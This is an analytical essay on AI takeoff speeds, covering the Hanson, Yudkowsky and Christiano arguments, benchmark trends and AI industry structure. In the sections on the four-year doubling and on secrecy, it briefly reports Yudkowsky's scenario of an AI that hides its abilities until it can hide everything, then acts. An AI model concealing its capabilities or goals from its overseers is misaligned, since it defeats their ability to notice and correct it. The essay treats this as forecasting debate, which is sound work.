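1. In most fields, most of the value of innovation comes from many small innovations.
2. AI research is not an exception.
3. A team gets far ahead of its rivals only by finding an unusually large innovation.
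4. Many teams will therefore share in AI progress, and their systems will have similar abilities.

The evidence for the first premise is good for refinements of existing methods but weak for separate inventions ranked by value. Most of the debate has been about the other two premises.

Hanson accepts that single innovations have occasionally supplied much of the value, as with nuclear weapons and the origin of humans. But he distrusts AI researchers' sense that their field is special, because they often say their own project is huge and will soon do everything. In his interview with AI Impacts, he recalled that people in the 1960s expected a machine that could play chess to be able to do anything. He also argued that progress should be fairly smooth even when ideas are big, because a fundamental insight usually needs many small matching insights before it works.

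### AlphaGo Zero

Google's AI laboratory DeepMind built AlphaGo, which learned Go partly from records of human games. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started from the rules and learned by playing against itself. Yudkowsky pointed out that AlphaGo Zero improved very quickly without redesigning itself, so a sudden leap might not require an AI that improves its own design. AlphaGo Zero also learned without drawing on centuries of human work on Go, whereas Yudkowsky took Hanson to believe that AI would advance slowly because it had to duplicate all the work of human civilisation.

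According to Yudkowsky, Hanson answered that such systems were still narrow and that things would change when they became general. Yudkowsky asked what would change Hanson's mind "short of the world actually ending".

Hanson replied that one unusually large earthquake or terrorist attack shouldn't much change anyone's estimate of how large such events usually are, and that the same goes for one big gain in AI. Two big gains in a row would be stronger evidence.

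Whether he is right depends on how people came to notice the event. Suppose the values of AI innovations follow a power law, and you think its exponent is equally likely to be 1.5 or 1.1, where the lower exponent means lumpier innovation. You pick one innovation at random and find that it is worth 100 times as much as the smallest. That result is about 4.6 times as likely if the exponent is 1.1, so your confidence in the lumpier distribution should rise from 50 to 82 per cent.

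But AlphaGo Zero wasn't picked at random, since people discuss it because it was one of the most impressive results in a large field. If the field has 1,000 innovations, at least one will probably be that large with either exponent, and learning that it exists should raise your confidence only to 61 per cent. Learning that there are at least two should raise it to 79 per cent. So Hanson seems right that AlphaGo Zero was weak evidence and that a second such case would matter more.

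Yudkowsky has since named other candidates. In 2021 he cited AlphaFold 2, a DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins and did far better than specialists had expected. Later that year he said the results reported for EfficientZero, a program that learns to play Atari video games, would falsify Christiano's gradualist view if true.

Christiano thought even AlphaGo was a smaller jump than Yudkowsky believed. He asked Yudkowsky to picture a graph of chess programs' strength over time and say whether neural networks made a noticeable jump in it. Hanson told AI Impacts that AlphaGo was a lump, but not out of line with the lumps of the previous 70 years of computing. He based this on how impressed people had been by earlier demonstrations, which is a poor measure of how large the advances were.

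### The citation test

Hanson also proposed a test that could change his mind. If machine learning were unusually lumpy, a few of its papers should receive an unusually large share of the field's citations. Citations are distributed among papers in nearly the same way in most fields, so an exception should be easy to see. Hanson predicted that recent machine learning would show the usual distribution.

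An ordinary citation curve is weak support for Hanson's view, though an unusual one would count against it. He admits that citations might depend on a paper's rank within its field, in which case even a very lumpy field would have an ordinary curve. He wants clear evidence before he accepts that citations work this way, but the similarity between fields fits either explanation.

He later suggested comparing the values of patents in computing and AI with those in other subjects. That would be a better test, because financial returns vary far more than citations do. Neither test would detect methods a company keeps secret, though these could give it a lead.

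Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, questioned the whole approach in a discussion with Yudkowsky, Christiano and the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress. There may be an undiscovered algorithm that can reason about science as well as a person without enormous computing power. Bensinger said that whether one exists is a fact about the physical world, and he didn't see how the small size of most innovations bears on it.

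Someone who doesn't know that fact can still use the usual size of innovations as a guide. Whether a stretch of seabed holds a giant oil field depends only on the geology there, but a company that hasn't drilled should expect an ordinary field. The usual field size becomes less useful as the company learns about the site. Hanson's second premise is therefore a reasonable starting point, but direct evidence about how intelligence works could outweigh it.

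### The lead from an ordinary innovation

Even if AI innovations are no lumpier than those in other fields, an ordinary large innovation might put a team well ahead. Suppose a field makes steady progress for ten years, and the values of its innovations follow a power law with an exponent of 1.5. One team has the largest innovation to itself and shares all the others with its rivals. The next table shows how far ahead that team would be.

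| Innovations in ten years | Share of progress from the largest | Lead |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8.7% | 10 months |
| 10,000 | 1.6% | 2 months |
| 1 million | 0.34% | 12 days |

A ten-month lead would mean little in shipbuilding, but in a field where performance doubles every four months, it would make the leader's system about six times as good as its rivals'. Hanson's conclusion therefore depends on how many innovations AI needs, how unequal they are, how fast the field moves, and how soon rivals can copy the leader.

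A team might also lead without any large innovation. Yudkowsky argued that many parts of AlphaFold 2 had precedents around the field, but that only DeepMind knew how to combine them. This is a good objection to Hanson's third premise, and it fits Hanson's own remark that big ideas need many small ones to make them work. A team consistently better at finding and combining small improvements could build up a long lead, at least until its rivals hired its staff or learned its methods.

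### Thresholds

Yudkowsky's other main argument is that small improvements can have almost no effect until one of them crosses a threshold, as with the first nuclear bomb. In comments from September 2021, included in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), he also discussed the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite in a Chicago squash court. An hour before the pile could sustain a chain reaction, it was close to doing so but not nearly as useful.

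In a chain reaction, each generation of neutrons produces the next. If each neutron produces *k* new ones on average, then after *n* generations

number of neutrons = starting number × *k*<sup>*n*</sup>

If *k* is 0.999, only about 1 in 22,000 of the reactor's original number of neutrons remain after 10,000 generations. If *k* is 1.001, there are about 22,000 times as many as at the start. Raising *k* by 0.2 per cent therefore multiplies the final number of neutrons by several hundred million. Yudkowsky expects small changes to have similarly large effects when AI becomes able to improve itself.

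He concludes more generally that a system with 19 of the 20 necessary insights need not have 95 per cent of the final system's ability, let alone 95 per cent of its effect on the world. For example, the Wright brothers' earlier prototypes were not aeroplanes that flew 80 per cent slower, and no cryptocurrency launched a year before Bitcoin with 95 per cent of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions.

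These examples show that a smooth change in an input can have an abrupt effect, but people who measure the right quantity may still anticipate it. Engineers who know that *k* has reached 0.99 can prepare for it to reach 1, just as people who followed the range of aeroplanes could expect one to cross the Atlantic. With AI, however, nobody knows which quantity to watch or where its threshold lies.

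A threshold also doesn't guarantee a long lead. The Soviet Union tested its first nuclear bomb in 1949, four years after the United States. A four-year lead could be decisive in some circumstances, but its length depended on how close the Soviet Union was to building a bomb and how much it could copy, not on how suddenly the first bomb worked.

### Why a slightly worse system might come first

In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) argued for gradual change without relying on the usual size of innovations. A slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will probably build a slightly worse AI before anyone builds an incredibly powerful one. That AI would already transform the world, with economic and military effects almost as large as those of the more powerful one.

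Investors connect these two steps. Suppose a company can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world. Christiano argued that six months earlier, somebody could almost certainly have justified spending half as much on an AI that would merely transform the economy, because it would have earned enormous profits in the meantime. A large gap between one system and the next would mean that investors had missed an obvious opportunity.

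Yudkowsky replied that this assumes there are no thresholds. If half the training produces a system with little value, nobody has missed an opportunity by not building it. He accepted that a company might make money for a few months from an excellent translation program before a far more powerful AI arrived, but not that such products would transform the economy first.

The disagreement is therefore mainly about the second step. A slightly worse system almost always comes first in some sense, but its value depends on the task. A translator who makes 5 per cent more mistakes is still useful, but a bridge that covers 95 per cent of a river is not. AI does many kinds of work, and much of it seems more like translation, so some value should appear early. But for the work that matters most for a decisive advantage, a slightly worse system could be useless.

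Christiano himself gives a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, according to the blog post *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

### A four-year doubling before a one-year doubling

To make his view testable, Christiano predicted that world output would double over a complete four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. World output currently grows just under 3 per cent a year, so it doubles about every 25 years. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 per cent a year. If the four-year doubling comes first, people should have several years in which AI is obviously transforming the economy.

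Yudkowsky said he would happily argue that no four-year doubling will come first. He expected growth to continue at about 5 per cent a year until an AI suddenly killed everyone. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he co-founded, published his comments in November (MIRI, 2021).

One of his reasons is regulation. An AI that designs a vaccine in an hour instead of a day would make little difference if approval takes months, and governments could keep capable self-driving cars off the roads. Another is deception. An AI that could hide only 95 per cent of what it was doing would have a reason to wait, and might seem harmless until it could hide everything. Economic growth could then stay normal while AI abilities rose smoothly.

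The test can also fail for a purely arithmetical reason. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* considers a world where AI is a perfect substitute for human labour:

world output = human output + AI output

Suppose human output stays at 1 and AI output triples every year. World output first doubles within a year when AI output rises from 1 to 3, which takes the total from 2 to 4. Over the previous four years, AI output rose from 1/81 to 1, which took the total from about 1.01 to 2, just short of doubling.

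If AI output grows a little more slowly than this, the four-year doubling comes first and Christiano is right. If it quadruples every year, the first one-year doubling takes the total from 1.5 to 3, after growth of only about 50 per cent in the previous four years. AI output grows smoothly and exponentially in both cases. The result of the test therefore depends on how fast AI grows as well as how smoothly, and Christiano's prediction could fail without any jump in AI's abilities.

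The test has also failed in the past, if the early figures are right. AI Impacts looked for periods in which world output doubled without first doubling over a period four times as long. It found two, around the time farming began. Christiano doubts the figures, and estimates of output that far back are certainly poor.

### Humans and chimpanzees

Yudkowsky relies most heavily on human evolution. Brains grew larger over hundreds of millions of years without any species developing science or advanced technology. Then, within about seven million years of separating from chimpanzees, our lineage could build nuclear reactors. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* scales the roughly 500 million years since complex animals appeared down to the history of AI research since 1955, which makes seven million years about one year. The post calls the comparison forced, but if AI went from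 a chimpanzee's level to a human's in about a year, there would be no time for a four-year doubling.

Christiano answered that evolution did not select chimpanzees for their ability to do science or invent tools. Simple changes could therefore have made them much better at both, but there was little selection pressure for those changes. AI companies want their products to be useful, so they should find such improvements early. The blog post compares evolution to a company that makes excellent products but forgets to hire a sales department. Its sales would rise sharply when it hired one, but most companies don't make that mistake.

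Yudkowsky replied that Christiano was explaining away the most relevant case. Natural selection adds only a few genes at a time, so a fairly small change must have extended an ape's abilities to a huge range of new tasks. Brains that evolved to chip stone axes and outwit other humans could later work out nuclear physics. If such a change was possible in biological brains, AI developers might find a similar one.

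Hanson reads the evolutionary evidence differently. He told AI Impacts that, according to research on human uniqueness, language and culture came from several modest improvements to the brain, without any clear difference in its basic design. Culture then let people accumulate knowledge over generations. He thinks intelligence consists mostly of many specialised tools, but said evidence of important design differences between human and other primate brains could change his mind.

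The human case shows that a modest change in design can eventually have enormous effects. It is much weaker evidence of how likely this is in AI, because it is a single case and evolution had no aim. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who criticised Christiano's answer in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, likewise moved only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff.

### A forecast about school mathematics

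Christiano and Yudkowsky could each find past examples that supported his view, so they looked for a question on which their predictions differed. They chose the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school pupils. Christiano gave AI about an 8 per cent chance of winning a gold medal by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave it more than 16 per cent. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano also gave a 4 per cent chance that AI would solve the hardest problem in any of the contests from 2022 to 2025.

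In July 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) announced that an advanced version of its Gemini model had scored 35 out of 42 points, enough for a gold medal. OpenAI reported the same score for an experimental model, which solved the first five problems but not the sixth, according to *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* (2025).

Yudkowsky thought the gold medal at least twice as likely as Christiano did, so the result favours his view by a factor of about two. Someone who had thought the two equally reliable should now give Yudkowsky about a 67 per cent chance of being the better forecaster on such questions, a small increase from 50 per cent. The forecast was also about speed, and a gold medal could have come from smooth progress that was faster than Christiano expected.

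The result fits Hanson's view better than Yudkowsky's on whether one project will pull far ahead. Two companies got the same score in the same month, reaching a level that both forecasters had considered unlikely.

### Lumpy, broad and secret

In 2023 Hanson put the probability of a local takeoff at much less than 1 per cent. He thinks few technologies are lumpy, few are broadly useful and few stay secret for long, so even fewer have all three features. The feared scenario also requires that the AI pursue its own goals, that those goals change radically as it grows, and that its owners not notice.

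A technology with three rare features is always at least as rare as a technology with any one of them. How much rarer it is depends on whether the features tend to occur together:

*P*(all three) = *P*(lumpy) × *P*(broad, if lumpy) × *P*(secret, if lumpy and broad)

Suppose each of the three features occurs in one technology in ten. If the features are independent, only one technology in a thousand has all three. But lumpiness and breadth are probably correlated, because an invention that helps with many tasks is worth more than one that helps with only one. Electricity was valuable for this reason, although its benefits arrived slowly.

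The effect of secrecy is harder to judge. A government or company has more reason to hide a large advance than a small one, and the United States kept its work on the atomic bomb secret. But a broadly useful technology has many potential customers, and a company that sells it to them reveals at least what it can do. A company that used a powerful AI only for its own research would avoid revealing this.

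A more serious difficulty is that developers of advanced AI are aiming for breadth: they are trying to build systems that can do most kinds of work. An analysis of what happens if they succeed should therefore set the probability of breadth close to 1. The next table uses made-up probabilities to show how much these assumptions matter.

| Assumption | Lumpy | Broad, if lumpy | Secret, if both | All three |
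|---|---|---|---|---|
| The features are independent | 10% | 10% | 10% | 0.1% |
| Advanced AI is broad by design | 10% | 100% | 10% | 1% |
| Developers also hide big advances more often | 10% | 100% | 30% | 3% |

The last figure is 30 times the first, though still small. Hanson's other conditions would reduce it further, but they may not be independent either. For example, if an AI hid its abilities, as Yudkowsky expects, its owners would also find it harder to notice a change in its goals. Hanson is right that a scenario with many requirements deserves scepticism, but "much less than 1 per cent" seems too confident.

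Yudkowsky's more recent case for alarm depends less on one project leaping ahead. In the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Nate Soares argue that life on Earth will end if AI companies succeed in building AI that is smarter than humans at everything, which The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* describes as the book's central claim. That claim could be true even if several companies succeeded at about the same time. In 2021 Yudkowsky had already told Christiano that a few profitable years beforehand would not change the outcome. Hanson's argument about small innovations responds to the fear of a single dominant AI, so it does not answer this newer case even if all its premises hold.

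## How smooth measured AI progress has been

The debate about gradual AI progress has relied heavily on comparisons with reactors, aeroplanes and apes. Researchers now also test AI models often enough to plot their progress directly. Measures that combine many tests have risen fairly steadily in recent years, but scores on some individual tests have gone from almost zero to almost perfect within months.

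### An index of many tests

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI, publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines models' scores on more than three dozen tests into a single rating. A model needs scores on at least four of these tests to be rated. The index has no natural units, so Epoch AI sets the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, and 150 to GPT-5, from August 2025.

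Progress sped up once and has been close to linear since. According to Epoch AI, the best score rose by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and by about 15 a year afterwards, though Epoch warns that its figures from before 2023 are very uncertain. A later estimate puts the rate from September 2024 at 14 points a year. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, so the rate since GPT-5 was about 16 points a year.

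The speed-up roughly coincided with the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. OpenAI released o1-mini and o1-preview in September 2024. The best non-reasoning models improved by only 6 points a year.

The change was abrupt enough to count as a small jump. Claude 3.5 Sonnet held the top score, 130, in June 2024, and the full version of o1 scored 142.7 six months later. At 8 points a year, that gain would have taken about 19 months, so o1 came about 13 months early. By the same calculation at 14 points a year, none of the next eleven records, up to June 2026, came more than two months early.

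Thirteen months of progress is much less than the centuries that AI Impacts found for bridges and telegraphs, though AI also moves much faster. The index also can't detect very small jumps. The 90 per cent interval for Claude Fable 5, which set the record in June 2026, runs from 159.3 to 165.8, which equals more than five months of progress.

The record score has also gone unbroken for long periods. GPT-4 held it for almost a year from March 2023, until Claude 3 Opus passed it by 0.3 points. That lead was the longest of any model, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

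Averaging helps to explain why the index is so steady. If a model improves a lot on one test and hardly at all on the others, the index moves little, just as one firm's leap barely moves national output. Measured progress also depends on which tests are used. Epoch AI found a speed-up on several measures of AI progress, but warns that it may not extend to tasks whose answers are hard to check.

### Longer tasks and hacking

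METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates each model's 50 per cent time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes in half its attempts. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) gives horizons of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5, which implies a doubling about every five months. METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, so the horizon had doubled about every three and a half months since GPT-5.

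This trend was roughly exponential, with a 40 per cent speed-up in October 2024, according to Epoch AI. METR then ran out of tasks long enough to extend it. It estimated Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon as "at least 16 hours" and said in May 2026 that its tests could not reliably measure longer ones. The series therefore can't show whether later models stayed on the trend, jumped above it or fell below it.

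In November 2026 METR published an assessment of AI research at Anthropic and saw no clear bottleneck over the next 12 months, according to the dashboard Globaia. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check this judgement.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests how well models can hack computer systems on their own. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), it reported results above both of its earlier trend estimates. This is better evidence of a sudden gain than anything in METR's series, but a rising growth rate would also push results above an old trend. Some cybersecurity tests have also reached their limit. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 100 per cent on ExploitBench.

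### Single tests that jumped

*Claude Debuts Another Opus* describes ARC-AGI-3 as a test of how efficiently AI systems learn to act in unfamiliar interactive environments. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best score was 0.50 per cent. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16 per cent on 24 July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on 3 September.

The last figure comes from the foundation's Standard harness, the software that connects any company's model to the test. OpenAI advertises a score of 99.9 per cent, which Astra achieved with a different harness that includes features OpenAI designed. The technology company noze points out in *GPT-6 Astra* that a score that changes so much with the software measures the whole system, not just the model. Trends should therefore be based on the Standard figure.

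From March to July, the best score rose by 29.66 points, or about 7.4 points a month. At that rate, the next 32.54 points would have taken 4.4 months, but they took about 1.4, so GPT-6 Astra came about three months earlier than that rate implied.

That result depends on extrapolating in a straight line. The next table shows three ways of predicting the September score from the March and July scores. The last row assumes that the odds of success (the ratio of successes to failures) grow by the same factor each month, which produces an S-shaped curve.

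| Assumption | Predicted score on 3 September |
|---|---|
| The score gains the same number of points each month | 40% |
| The score grows by the same percentage each month | 121% |
| The odds of success grow by the same factor each month | 66% |
| Actual score | 62.7% |

Astra looks surprisingly good against the first line and a few days late against the third, while the second predicts an impossible score. All three lines fit the only two earlier results perfectly, so nobody could have known in July which to trust.

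As with AlexNet, the test's upper limit ruled out a large jump. Even a perfect score in September would have come only about eight months before the straight line predicted it.

Scores on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, show a similar leap. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10 per cent in early 2026. GPT-5.5 then reached about 75 per cent, and Claude Fable 5 reached 88 per cent in June. Epoch AI corrected many of the problems that month, so the early and late scores may not be fully comparable.

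The same three models score 150.0, 158.7 and 162.5 on the Epoch index. The first gain, of about 9 points, came with a rise of at least 65 percentage points on the mathematics test, and the second, of about 4 points, came with a rise of 13 percentage points. The test was most sensitive when models scored in the middle of its range.

Progress is uneven across skills, even after allowing for where each score sits in its range. When Anthropic replaced Fable 5.1 with Fable 5.2, the score on a coding test rose from 56.3 to 69.9 per cent, and that on a test with a simulated two-armed robot from 27.6 to 64.9 per cent, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. In terms of odds, the first gain is 1.8-fold and the second almost fivefold. Other skills have lagged. Results from a test based on a complex board game, which Epoch AI introduced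 in July 2026, suggested that AI still struggled to learn from experience.

*Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) proposes a "forecastability test", under which AI remains an ordinary technology as long as simple models of scaling predict its performance. Abrupt forecasting failures across many fields would suggest a break. Requiring failures in many fields is sensible because forecasts for single tests have failed repeatedly, whereas extending the index's trend from late 2024 would have come close to the actual value two years later.

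### How steady improvement can look sudden

Many tests give credit only for a completely correct result. Suppose a task has *n* steps, a model gets each step right with probability *p*, and one mistake ruins the task. If mistakes are independent, then

probability of success = *p*<sup>*n*</sup>

With 20 steps, raising *p* from 90 to 99 per cent raises success from 12 to 82 per cent. The effect depends on the length of the task:

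| Reliability at each step | 1 step | 5 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 59% | 12% | 0.003% |
| 95% | 95% | 77% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 99% | 95% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 90% |

The success rate on the 100-step task would barely change while per-step reliability rose from 90 to 95 per cent, and would then climb rapidly, even though mistakes at each step fell steadily throughout.

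The same formula shows how time horizons can grow exponentially. The number of steps at which success falls to 50 per cent is

*n* = ln(0.5) / ln(*p*) ≈ 0.69 / (1 − *p*)

The horizon is about 7 steps when the model errs on 10 per cent of steps, and about 69 when it errs on 1 per cent. If the error rate halves every four months, the horizon doubles every four months. Real models can notice and correct some of their mistakes, so they probably fail less quickly on long tasks than the formula implies.

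Researchers have argued about this effect in studies of how language models change with size. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) called an ability "emergent" if smaller models lacked it and larger ones had it. In arithmetic, for example, scores stayed near zero over a wide range of model sizes and then rose sharply. The paper pointed out that nobody could have predicted these abilities by extrapolating from the smaller models.

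Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the scoring caused much of the apparent jump in ability as models grew. A model that gets three digits of a four-digit sum right receives no credit if only the exact answer counts. When they gave credit for partly correct answers, the same models' results improved smoothly with size.

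Later work suggests that scoring isn't the whole explanation. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues (2024) found in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* that on some tasks, models did no better than guessing until their text predictions during training reached a certain quality, even when the scoring gave partial credit. Charlie Snell and colleagues (2024) found in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* that extra training on a task makes the ability to do it appear in weaker models. In some cases, this let them predict a larger model's improvement before anyone had trained it.

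Partial credit gives people more warning, but practical tasks often require full credit. An accountant can't use a total with one wrong digit, and a hacker who gets through nine of ten defences has not broken in. Such tasks have thresholds, like the reactor in Yudkowsky's example.

### Gains on ordinary work

If most jobs were like a 20-step task with no room for error, workers might see AI go from useless to competent very quickly. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) tested this on more than 6,000 tasks from the US Department of Labor's descriptions of occupations. They gave examples of each task to 41 language models, and people experienced in the work rated the answers from 1 to 9. An answer rated 7 or above was good enough to use without editing.

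The "crashing waves" of the title are abrupt gains on a narrow range of tasks. In that pattern, a model succeeds at most tasks up to a certain length and fails at most longer ones, so a slightly better model suddenly masters the tasks just beyond the old limit. With a "rising tide", success depends only weakly on length, and each new model does somewhat better at everything. Mertens and colleagues distinguished the two with the equation

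ln(odds of success) = α + β × log<sub>10</sub>(task length)

A strongly negative β means a crashing wave, and a β near zero means a rising tide. They estimated β at −0.27 for their workplace tasks, compared with −1.08 for METR's data, which come mainly from software and research tasks. A model that succeeds at 60 per cent of tasks of one length should therefore succeed at 53 per cent of tasks ten times as long with the workplace slope, and at 34 per cent with METR's.

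Newer models improved by similar amounts on short and long tasks, whereas making models larger helped mainly with short tasks. Between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, the best models' success rate on tasks that take a person about 90 minutes rose from roughly 60 to just over 70 per cent.

The flat slope makes time horizons misleading for this kind of work. With a β of −0.27, a gain of only about 2 percentage points in success rate doubles the task length that models can handle at a given success rate. That length doubled every 2.7 months, a shorter doubling time than in METR's trend, while success rates rose by 8 to 10 percentage points a year. Mertens and colleagues therefore prefer to measure progress by the change in success rate.

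They also checked whether the contrast with METR was an artefact. Leaving out METR's shortest tasks hardly changed its slope. Workers may have misjudged how long tasks take, which would flatten the curve, but the typical estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to explain the whole difference. The most likely reason for the difference is that software tasks often have one correct result, while a letter or a lesson plan can be good enough in many ways.

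The design of the study may still have made long tasks too easy. Each prompt contained all the information the model needed, and the model had to answer in at most 700 words. An employee who takes a week to write a report may spend most of that time finding documents, asking colleagues and correcting earlier drafts, none of which the models had to do. The sample also includes only tasks on which GPT-4 estimated that AI could save at least 10 per cent of a worker's time.

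Even with METR's steeper slope, a β of −1.08, the success rate on a task of fixed length would take about four and a half years to rise from 10 to 90 per cent if time horizons doubled every four months. The slope for one company's successive models could be steeper, because pooling many models can flatten it.

If the trend continues, Mertens and colleagues expect that by 2030 models will have success rates of 88 to 97 per cent on most of the tasks in their study, where success means work that is at least minimally acceptable. They regard this as a fast scenario. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six current models on Epoch AI's own work, including the two with the highest scores on the Epoch index. None met the stricter standard that Epoch expects of an employee.

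### How much one invention contributed

Steady results don't show whether the ideas behind them were large or small. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) examined this for the methods used to train language models by asking how much less computing a new method needs to match the old one's performance. Anson Ho and colleagues (2024) had earlier estimated that better methods cut the computing needed by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023.

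Gundlach and colleagues trained small models with and without various innovations. Most of the innovations saved less than half the computing on their own. Their effects partly overlapped, so together they gave a 7.9-fold gain in efficiency, compared with the 21.7-fold gain that multiplying their separate effects would suggest.

The largest change was the Transformer, the design behind most current language models, which Google researchers published in 2017. It replaced the LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text one piece at a time. Another important change, Chinchilla scaling, better balanced the size of a model with the amount of text used to train it. The table gives the estimated gains at the amounts of computing developers used in 2023. The shares use a logarithmic scale.

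| Change | Reduction in computing needed | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to early Transformers | 352-fold | 72% |
| Chinchilla scaling | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| All other changes included | 2.6-fold | 12% |
| Total | About 3,360-fold | 100% |

A single invention that accounts for 72 per cent of the progress is clearly a lump, and it is the strongest direct evidence here against Hanson's premise that AI research is no exception. It lends less support to the fear that one project will leap far ahead, because Google published the design and its rivals could use it.

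The Transformer's share is uncertain because the estimates for 2023 extrapolate from models with fewer than 30 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and a small error in the slope makes a large difference over that distance. The total is also 6.5 times smaller than Ho and colleagues' figure. If other innovations explain that whole gap, the Transformer's share falls to 59 per cent. A historian could also divide the Transformer into several inventions, since it combined ideas that researchers had already used separately.

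The study stops in 2023, so it leaves out reasoning models. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning improved models as much as a tenfold increase in training compute would. That would make it another large innovation, though it also made models more expensive to run. Their experiments didn't test better training data either. Patel and Han (2026) argue in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* that data now matter most.

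The Transformer's efficiency advantage grows with the amount of computing, so its gains did not come in a single large jump. In the experiments, it was 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM at a low level of performance and 29 times as efficient at a higher one. At the amounts of computing used in 2017, the estimated advantage is about 77 times. The computing that developers used for notable models grew about fourfold a year, so the same invention kept producing larger gains. Someone who measured progress against LSTMs would have seen a steady yearly improvement even if nobody had invented anything after 2017.

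This also makes the next large innovation hard to recognise. A method that looks only slightly better in a cheap experiment, or even slightly worse, might be far better in a model that costs a million times as much to train. And if most of the measured improvement in methods came from spending more on computing, a slowdown in that spending would slow progress in methods as well as in computing.

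## Whether AI will come from many suppliers or a few

Google's rivals were free to use the Transformer, but they needed enormous amounts of computing to get its full benefit, which few companies can afford. The number of companies that supply AI will depend partly on that cost and partly on how many jobs a single system can do well.

### One general system or many services

In 2019 Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his ideas about nanotechnology, published a report arguing that advanced AI would consist of many specialised services, often from separate firms. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah summarises the idea in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). A service is an AI system that does a limited task, such as translating a document, with limited resources and in a limited time. The collection can still be general, because building a new service is a task that a service can do. If a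 hospital needs to read a new kind of scan, a service that builds other services can train a new system or combine existing ones.

Drexler thinks specialisation is efficient, for the same reason that people specialise. A racing car is built for speed and a bus for carrying passengers, and few people would want one vehicle for both. He also thinks specialisation is safer. A translation service doesn't need a long-term plan, and people can monitor what services send to one another even if they can't see how each one works inside.

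Shah doubted the efficiency argument. In image recognition and language processing, a single system trained on the whole task had beaten systems that engineers assembled from separate parts. He expected specialised services to come first, because they need less computing, but he thought a single general system would outperform them at most tasks once someone could build it.

Drexler wants people to divide a goal such as curing cancer into narrower tasks and check each one. Peter McCluskey, another reader of the report, whom Hanson quotes, worried that this could delay a cure by hours or months compared with a single system that worked alone. Another critic in Hanson's post argues that many complex tasks don't divide neatly, and that services that need the same abilities would be cheaper to merge.

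Hanson replied that people have made this mistake before. Marx overestimated how easily firms could grow, and novice programmers overestimate how easily they can build large software without dividing it into parts. Hanson expects the usual limits on firm size to make AI suppliers specialise too. If large AI firms are dangerous, he would change the policies that favour them, such as incentives to pool patents and the lack of common-carrier rules, which require network owners to serve all customers on equal terms.

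Shah has been closer to right on the technical question. One language model can now translate, write software and solve mathematics problems, and such models arrived before anyone had built a comprehensive set of specialised services. Drexler acknowledged in 2023 that he had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services, but that language models, a single general technology, could provide many of them. He added that developers still adapt general models to particular jobs through extra training and instructions.

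AI products look more like Drexler's forecast. A law firm and a software company may rent the same model through different applications, each with its own data, tools and checks. Hanson was right that AI systems would keep a lot of internal structure, but much of that structure now surrounds a general model instead of replacing it.

Costs help explain the mixture. Suppose a general model costs 1 cent each time someone uses it. A specialised model that does one task equally well costs 0.2 cents per use, but $20 million to develop. It saves 0.8 cents per use, so it pays for itself after 2.5 billion uses. A company would build a specialised model for a very common task, such as filtering email, and use the general model for thousands of rarer tasks.

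Several companies can compete to supply general models, and one company can own hundreds of specialised services. So even if Drexler or Shah were completely right, that would not settle how many suppliers there will be.

### Who owns the parts of the industry

Frost, Rishabh and Shreeti (2026), in *Global giants in the AI supply chain*, divide the industry into five layers: computing hardware, infrastructure such as data centres, data, models, and applications. The paper comes from the Bank for International Settlements, an organisation owned by central banks. In the early 2000s, the large listed American companies in the study were active in two layers on average. They are now active in three or four, and some in all five. They also took part in nearly 70 per cent of recent investment deals involving developers of AI models.

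This is more integration than we would expect from Hanson's argument, though these companies still buy a lot from others. OpenAI and Anthropic develop some of the best models but sell little computing or infrastructure, and get much of their own capacity through partnerships. Chip manufacturers such as TSMC mostly stay in one layer.

The giants have a much larger share of investment than of sales. At the end of 2024, the listed American giants accounted for 21 per cent of capital spending by listed US companies outside finance and property, and for 11 per cent of revenue. In Korea, the equivalent shares were 26 and 12 per cent.

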